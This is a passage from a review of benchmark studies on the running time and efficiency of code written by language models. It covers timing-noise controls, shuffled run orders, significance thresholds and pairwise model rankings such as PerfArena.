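The six comparisons are also not fully independent, because each family has one model that appears in two of them. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o was faster than both of the other GPT models, while the original CodeLlama and the original DeepSeek-Coder were each slower than both of their variants. If the tool reused one set of timings for each shared model, unusual timing sessions for those three models could explain all six results.

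The DeepSeek-Coder results fit this suspicion. Abbassi and colleagues suggest that the merged version writes faster code because one of the models in the merge had trained on LeetCode-style problems. The version fine-tuned on Kotlin included no such model, yet its code was faster than the original model's on 76 tasks, almost as many as the merged version's 79. Both versions were compared with the same original model, so either its code or its timings may explain the similar counts.

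A third possibility is a real but trivial difference in the code. If one model habitually adds an import statement or an example call, and the timing includes it, all its programs will be slightly slower. GPT-4o left out more imports and declarations on HumanEval+ than either of the other GPT models, but the difference was only about 11 percentage points, too small to account for changes on 65% and 80% of the tasks.

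### Using identical code as a control

Abbassi and colleagues noticed that the two models sometimes wrote identical programs, and that different readings for these programs created false positives. They therefore had the tool compare the programs' abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its spacing or comments. If two trees matched, the tool skipped the measurement and assumed equal time and memory. The results stayed essentially the same, so they concluded that the problem had little effect.

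That conclusion is stronger than the check supports. If few pairs were identical, skipping them couldn't change the totals much, even if the other timings were wrong. Unless it ignores names, a tree comparison can also treat two programs as different because of one renamed variable. And the paper describes the check as part of the comparison with the LLM judge, which involved only CodeLlama and its fine-tuned version.

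The identical pairs would have been more useful as a control. The two programs in each pair have the same true running time, so any significant difference between them is a false alarm. If 2% of the pairs had shown a significant difference, with neither model favored, the timings would look trustworthy, but if the fine-tuned model had appeared faster in 60% of them, most of its apparent advantage could have come from the machine.

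In *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, Abedi and Brecht (2017) used this kind of control to test experimental methods. They took benchmark scores that other researchers had recorded every hour for a month on rented Amazon servers, and labelled some A and others B, although all came from the same benchmark. They then compared averages of 20 scores and counted a difference if the 95% confidence intervals for A and B didn't overlap.

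When 20 A trials came before 20 B trials, 12 of the 14 sets of records produced false differences, in 4% to 14.9% of comparisons. In the worst case, a system appeared 37.8% better than itself. Kalibera and Jones note that two such confidence intervals should fail to overlap by chance less than 1% of the time if the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. Rented servers are noisier than an isolated machine, so these rates don't apply to ReCatcher, but they show that confidence intervals don't protect against a change that happens between the A and B trials.

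### Mixing the runs

If the runs of programs A and B are interleaved, both get slow readings when the machine slows down halfway through. Strictly alternating A and B can still create a false difference between them. In one of Abedi and Brecht's records, the server's speed rose and fell in a regular rhythm, and for several days the odd-numbered trials mostly scored lower than the even-numbered ones, so alternating made A and B appear to differ. Abedi and Brecht therefore recommend shuffling the order within each round, for example A, B, then B, A, then B, A again. The false differences disappeared with this shuffling. *ElastiBench* (2024), a system for benchmarking software on cloud services, also uses a random order. When it ran the same version of a program twice as a control, some individual readings differed widely, but the analysis found no performance change.

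Both programs can run at the same time on one machine, as in *Duet Benchmarking* (2020), so that an interruption is likely to slow both. The method then compares readings taken at the same moment. To check that the shared interruptions explained the method's gain in accuracy, the study shuffled the readings so that each comparison paired readings from unrelated moments. The gain almost vanished, falling to factors of 1.02 and 1.03 on two sets of programs, where 1 means no gain.

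### Deciding how much slower counts

Interleaving removes false differences, but it doesn't prevent the test from flagging real ones that are too small to matter. A minimum difference does. Koch, Heisterberg and colleagues (2026), in *AdapBench*, combine the two in a tool that compares versions of the same software. For each pair of readings, s₁ and s₂, they calculate

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂).

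If the readings are 103 and 100 milliseconds, d is 3/203, or about 0.015. If the machine becomes 10% slower, the readings rise to 113.3 and 110 milliseconds, but d stays the same.

Koch and colleagues count a change only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies outside the band from −3% to +3%. If the whole interval lies inside the band, they conclude that there is no relevant change. If it crosses an edge of the band, they draw no conclusion. ReCatcher combines the last two outcomes into a single category, "no significant difference". As a control, Koch and colleagues ran 127 Go benchmarks with identical code on both sides of the comparison, taking 500 measurements of each, and got no false alarms.

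The right minimum depends on the noise and on what users care about. For TRACE, Gong and colleagues chose 5% because their own readings typically varied by less than 3% and an earlier study had reported variation of up to 5%. Rua and colleagues also set their tie margins from measured noise. Before they add a machine to a group, they time a fixed calibration program on it, and its typical reading must be within 5% of the first machine's. For ReCatcher, running such a program at the start and end of every session would have shown whether the machine changed speed between its runs of different models.

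### How to settle the GPT-4o-mini result

A new experiment could run the HumanEval+ programs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in shuffled rounds and count only differences of at least, say, 5%. It could also time GPT-4o's programs again in a later session, as if they came from a third model, and repeat the shuffled comparison with larger inputs. The results would differ depending on which of the possible explanations is correct.

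| Cause of the original slowdown | Shuffled runs, original inputs | GPT-4o's programs in two sessions | Shuffled runs, larger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini writes slower algorithms | Slowdown remains | No difference | Slowdown grows |
| GPT-4o-mini's code has a small fixed cost | Slowdown remains if above 5% | No difference | Slowdown shrinks towards zero |
| Conditions differed between sessions | Slowdown disappears | Most tasks may shift in one direction | No slowdown |

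Repeating GPT-4o's programs is the weakest of these tests because two sessions may have similar conditions by chance, so finding no difference between them wouldn't prove that the original sessions were alike. The shuffled runs don't depend on chance in this way.

Larger inputs also make slowdowns easier to detect. A HumanEval+ function may finish in microseconds, so a real slowdown of 10% could be too small to notice. When Rua and colleagues selected LeetCode problems, they dropped any whose median accepted Python submission ran for less than 10 milliseconds, because such short runs can't be timed reliably.

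The dataset *ReCatcher results* (2025) contains both the generated code and the test results, so nobody would need to query the old models again. If each recorded timing is labelled with its program, other researchers could average the readings per program, calculate effect sizes and check the identical pairs. Only the run order requires new measurements, and the two models produced at most 3,280 HumanEval+ programs in total.

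## What comparisons of many models have found

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's correct programs took 3.12 times as long, on average, as human reference solutions. In 2025, Islam, Jonnala and colleagues used most of the same problems and references in *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs*, and found that DeepSeek-V3's programs took only 2% longer than the references. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that models' accepted programs usually ran faster than most human submissions. Newer models explain some of this change, but the studies also differ in what they compare the code with and which problems they count.

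### One set of references, two very different ratios

The GPT-4 figure comes from EffiBench, a collection of 1,000 LeetCode problems. Islam and colleagues reused the collection but dropped 110 problems whose reference solutions gave errors and 12 that lacked full tests, leaving 878. They gave each of 20 models up to 25 attempts per problem, with feedback after each failure, and timed the first program that passed. On the 298 problems that all 20 models solved, the reference solutions averaged 74.16 milliseconds. The models' averages ranged from 75.64 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3 to 147.95 for GPT-4 Turbo, about twice the reference time.

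A fixed overhead may explain part of the gap between the two studies. In one EffiBench breakdown, which covers some of the problems, most models' average time ratios were close to 3, and many of their worst ratios were hardly higher. Claude 3 Sonnet's 61 correct programs averaged 3.17 times the reference time, and the worst took 3.75 times. Poor algorithms would normally produce a wider range, with ratios near 1 on some problems and far higher on others. The programs' peak memory was also close to twice the reference's on nearly every problem. Loading a large library before each generated program, but not before the references, could produce both patterns if it took about 0.2 seconds and 25 MB. This is an inference from the figures, and Huang and colleagues instead attribute the high ratios to the models writing less efficient code.

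In the same breakdown, a single problem can determine or noticeably change a model's average. StarCoder2-15B's average ratio of 3.20 comes from the only problem it solved. Claude 3 Haiku solved 70 problems and averaged 3.61, but one of its programs took 28.75 times as long as the reference. Without that program, its average would be about 3.25.

### A few slow programs can decide a ranking

Islam and colleagues also compared 11 of their models on the 576 problems that all 11 had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second of 20 on the smaller set but eighth of 11 on this larger one. The larger set must contain the smaller one, so each model's average on the other 278 problems follows from its averages on the two sets.

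| Code from | 298 problems (ms) | 576 problems (ms) | Implied average on the other 278 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 74.16 | 69.36 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.64 | 80.45 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.05 | 121.34 | 168 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 147.95 | 117.10 | 84 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the slowest of the 20 models on the first 298 problems but about level with DeepSeek-V3 on the other 278. A few extremely slow programs could easily cause this change, while a general difference in skill would be unlikely to vary so much between the two sets. GPT-4 Turbo's programs took 22 seconds longer in total than the references on the 298 problems, and one or two very slow programs could account for all of that. Some solutions are far less efficient than the reference, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro's worst, which used 449 times as much energy.

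*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) found a similar concentration in a different kind of task. Eleven language models translated problems into equations and constraints, which a separate program called a solver then solved. Depending on the model, the slowest tenth of the correct runs took between 68% and 76% of the total solver time. Average time is the right measure for someone who has to pay for all of it, but a few slow runs can change how models rank on it.

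The study also found that models can look worse on the common set than on other tasks. On the 47 tasks that all 11 models solved, their versions ran slower than the expert's in 82.2% of comparisons, compared with 63.7% on the other tasks. In contrast, Islam and colleagues found that models looked worse on the larger and harder set, where DeepSeek-V3's programs were 16% slower than the references, compared with 2% slower on the smaller set.

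### Best human or typical human

The same program can look fast or slow depending on what it is compared with. Suppose five people's solutions to a problem take 50, 80, 100, 150 and 400 milliseconds, the fastest program from any model takes 75, and the program being measured takes 90. That program takes 1.8 times as long as the fastest human solution and 1.2 times as long as the fastest model-written program, but it is faster than three of the five human solutions.

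EffiBench-X (Qing and colleagues) compared programs written by 26 models with the fastest expert solution they had for each of 623 competition problems in six languages. Qwen3-32B scored highest on execution time, at about 62% of expert efficiency. That score counts failed programs as zero, and about 30% of its programs failed. The average for the programs that passed is 88%.

The median correct program was also closer to the expert's speed than the average was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's passing programs averaged 60% of expert speed, but its median program ran at 91%. If both figures cover the same programs, the slower half must have averaged below 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median was 97%, and its programs ran faster than the expert's on about a fifth of the problems.

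Qwen3-32B came first with 62.21%, and DeepSeek-R1 came second with 61.33%. This order is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1's scores averaged 62.45% when the team timed its programs three times.

Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding baseline for EvoCodeBench. They submitted code from seven models to LeetCode's judge for 100 recent problems in five languages and recorded what share of human submissions each accepted program beat. The average share was above 50% in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and language, and ranged from 49.9% for Grok 4.1 Fast in Python to 88.4% for GPT-5.2 in Kotlin. People who submit to LeetCode include beginners, and many stop once their program passes, so beating most of them is much easier than matching the best expert. The people who submit also differ by language, so it is risky to conclude that models write faster code in Kotlin than in Python.

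These averages cover only accepted programs, which can make a weak model look better than it is. In C++, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 11 of the 100 problems and its accepted programs beat 73.1% of human submissions on average, while GPT-5.2 solved 90 and beat 71.9%. This small difference is even less meaningful because the judge's timings are noisy.

### Data science

In Gong and colleagues' tests on the 1,000 data-science tasks of DSEffi-Bench, the human reference solutions scored 86.6% for efficiency. The best model, Kimi K2.5, scored 73.6% on the tasks it solved. The scale is logarithmic, so the effect of this 13-point gap on running time depends on how widely the solutions to a task vary in speed. On a task with the median spread, where the slowest solution takes 14.5 times as long as the fastest, the gap means running for about 1.4 times as long. This is only a rough guide because the two averages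 cover different tasks. The reference was also demanding, since two experienced programmers each wrote a solution, then chose the faster one or combined the two.

Among open-weight models, those trained specifically for code did worse than general ones, averaging 50.2% on the tasks they solved, against 64.3%. Writing efficient code depends largely on knowing the libraries. To find a running maximum within each group of a table, a program can call a built-in operation or pass every group to a Python function. Both give the same output, but the Python function is about ten times slower. Gong and colleagues traced 79% of the inefficiencies they examined to causes other than the algorithm's growth rate, so a model that does well on algorithm puzzles may still write slow data-science code. Results also differ by library. GPT-5.4 scored 78.9% on tasks for the numerical library NumPy but 53.6% on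 those for PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

### Larger models

Peng and colleagues tested 14 models on COFFE and found that larger models wrote correct code more often, but their code was not clearly faster. Qing and colleagues concluded that larger models in the same family generally write code that is more efficient and more often correct. The two findings conflict less once we divide Qing and colleagues' time scores by the models' pass rates.

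| Model | Time score with failures as zero | Pass rate | Time score over passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.4% | 53.5% | 85% |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.8% | 63.3% | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.7% | 17.2% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.5% | 28.3% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.6% | 33.5% | 50% |

When failures count as zero, the score rises with model size in both families. When only passing programs count (last column), the middle Qwen3 model does best and Gemma 3 gets slightly worse as it grows. The larger models also solved more problems, probably including harder ones, so these results don't prove that size makes code slower. They do suggest that most of the apparent gain in efficiency came from writing more programs that passed.

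### Thirteen recent models, compared in pairs

The most recent comparison, PerfArena, avoids several of these problems. Rua and colleagues collected 9,455 correct programs from 13 models in seven languages. Of these, 8,720 solve 99 LeetCode problems and 735 implement ten much heavier Benchmarks Game programs. They ranked the models by comparing them in pairs on the problems that both had solved.

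#### From duels to a ranking

Suppose models A and B have 100 duels. A's program is faster in 55, B's is faster in 35, and 10 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A has 60 wins and B has 40. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths, so strengths of 3 and 2 fit this result. Strengths of 6 and 4 would fit equally well, since only the ratio matters.

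With two models, the strengths add nothing to the win rate. The method becomes useful with a third model, C. If C beats B in 80% of their duels, its strength is 8, and its predicted chance of beating A is 8 / (8 + 3), or 73%. If C beats A only 65% of the time, no three strengths fit every result exactly, and the method uses the strengths that make the full set of results most likely. The method can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

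The table gives each model's average chance of winning a head-to-head comparison of execution time with one of the other 12 models. The costs are for LeetCode problems and include what the team paid for failed attempts.

| Model | LeetCode: pass rate | LeetCode: chance of winning | Heavy programs: pass rate | Heavy programs: chance of winning | Cost per correct LeetCode program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
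| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 100% | 72% | 1.09 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 97.1% | 63% | 1.50 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 56% | 98.6% | 59% | 1.18 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.1% | 54% | 97.1% | 44% | 0.75 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 53% | 97.1% | 65% | 2.88 cents |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.1% | 53% | 31.4% | 61% | 1.48 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 51% | 92.9% | 57% | 0.49 cents |
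| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 49% | 94.3% | 60% | 2.74 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 47% | 34.3% | 31% | 0.09 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 46% | 74.3% | 25% | 0.09 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.4% | 43% | 64.3% | 39% | 0.33 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 39% | 78.6% | 29% | 1.34 cents |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 90.0% | 45% | 1.56 cents |

#### The leader and its margin

GPT-6 Astra is the only model that no other model significantly beats on time, energy or peak memory, on either the LeetCode problems or the heavier programs. Each of the other models was compared with GPT-6 Astra on the problems that both solved. The other models' programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long on LeetCode and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier programs.

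Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is less certain. The two don't differ significantly on any measure on the LeetCode problems, and differ only in peak memory on the heavier programs. If memory were left out of the comparison, no model would beat either of them on either set.

Other models also beat GPT-6 Astra on many individual problems. On LeetCode, its programs took 1.73 times as long (geometric mean) as the fastest program any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem and language. Generating code with all 13 models and keeping the fastest program would therefore give much faster code than using only the top-ranked model. On each set, every model wrote at least one of the best programs for time, energy or memory.

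This baseline can't show how close the code is to the best possible, because if all 13 models missed a better algorithm, the fastest of their programs would still get a ratio of 1. The 1.73 is not comparable with EffiBench-X's 62%, because EffiBench-X uses human experts as the baseline and counts failures as zero.

#### Light and heavy programs

For the typical problem and language, the slowest correct program took 2.1 times as long as the fastest on LeetCode and 4.3 times as long on the heavier programs. In Le and colleagues' experiments, heavier tests also widened the differences between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most.

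Some models also changed rank. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was fourth on LeetCode but ninth on the heavier programs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rose from joint fifth to second. The heavier programs are different tasks as well as larger ones, and they offer more opportunities to use both of the machine's processor cores. Only ten heavier programs were tested, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

#### A tie that reflects missing data

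Eight models are tied leaders on time for the heavier programs, meaning that no model significantly beats them. GPT-5.4 mini is one of them because it solved only 24 of the 70 cases, too few to separate it statistically from the leader, even though its programs took 3.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same chance of winning (29% against 31%), but it isn't a tied leader because it solved 55 cases, enough to show a significant difference.

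To test whether a difference is significant, the team refits the statistical model 10,000 times, each time on ten problems drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. When a language model has solved few cases, its estimated strength varies greatly between draws, so even a large gap may not be significant. GLM-5.3 Flash, another tied leader, has an encouraging 61% chance of winning, but this estimate is just as uncertain because the model solved only 22 cases.

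#### The fastest model depends on the language

On LeetCode, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the other five languages. The rankings of models in the middle varied more between languages. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was second in C++ and tenth in Python.

Rankings in two languages would differ somewhat by chance, because each rests on fewer duels. To allow for this, Rua and colleagues shuffled the language labels within each problem and ranked the models again. Two shuffled rankings agreed on the order of about 86% of model pairs, but two real rankings agreed on only 75%, so the choice of language seems to affect the ranking. On the heavier programs, the real rankings agreed about as well as the shuffled ones, but ten problems per language may be too few to reveal an effect.

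### Pass rate and price are poor guides

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.6 both passed 98.4% of their LeetCode attempts, but GPT-5.5 had a 49% chance of winning a duel and Grok 4.6 had a 39% chance. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between pass rate and speed was +0.59 on both sets of problems, where +1 would mean identical rankings. Neither correlation was significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that pass rate and speed are unrelated, because a test with 13 models can easily miss a moderate correlation.

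The correlation also has the opposite sign from the −0.54 that TRACE found for translated code. The studies used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that correctness and speed have no consistent relationship, so anyone who cares about speed has to measure it directly.

A model's price was a poor predictor of how fast its code ran on the LeetCode problems. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 cost about two and a half times as much per correct program as GPT-6 Astra, and their code was slower than Astra's. The two cheapest models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about a twelfth as much as GPT-6 Astra, and their code took only 1.23 times as long to run as Astra's.

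On the heavier programs, more expensive models tended to write faster code, with a rank correlation of +0.81. Most of this came from the four models that cost least per attempt, which included the three whose code ran slowest. Without those four, the correlation fell to +0.53 and was no longer significant. Avoiding the cheapest models therefore seems sensible for heavy computation, but there is little evidence that choosing a still more expensive model leads to faster code.

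### The age of the models

Huang and colleagues and Islam and colleagues tested models that are now old, so the ratios they reported are poor estimates for current models. In PerfArena, newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had a 58% chance of winning a LeetCode duel, compared with 39% for Claude Opus 4.8. On the heavier programs, the chances were 63% and 29%.

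Ratios from different studies can't show how quickly models have improved, because the problems, baselines and machines changed too. Rua and colleagues say their problems and many fast solutions to them are almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model may reproduce an efficient program it has seen before. Qing and colleagues favoured problems released after October 2023 to reduce this risk, but that date helps little with models trained in 2026.

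### One machine and one program per problem

PerfArena's timings all come from one computer with a two-core Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. A program that divides its work among many cores could run much faster on a large server, but at most about twice as fast on this machine. A larger cache could also help some programs more than others. The rankings may hold on similar machines, but the study can't show whether they hold on different ones.

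Each model wrote only one program for each problem in each language, which also limits the conclusions. The effects of luck partly average out in the overall rankings, but the data can't show how consistent a model is, or which model would do best if a user generated ten programs and kept the fastest.

The rankings also do not cover models that revise their own code. In PerfArena, every model had one attempt and no feedback. Zhang and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash revise each solution up to three times, using results from LeetCode's judge. In C++, the number of problems it solved rose from 84 to 99 out of 100, and the average running time of its accepted programs fell from 266 to 143 milliseconds. The two averages cover different sets of problems, so the speedup from revision alone is uncertain.
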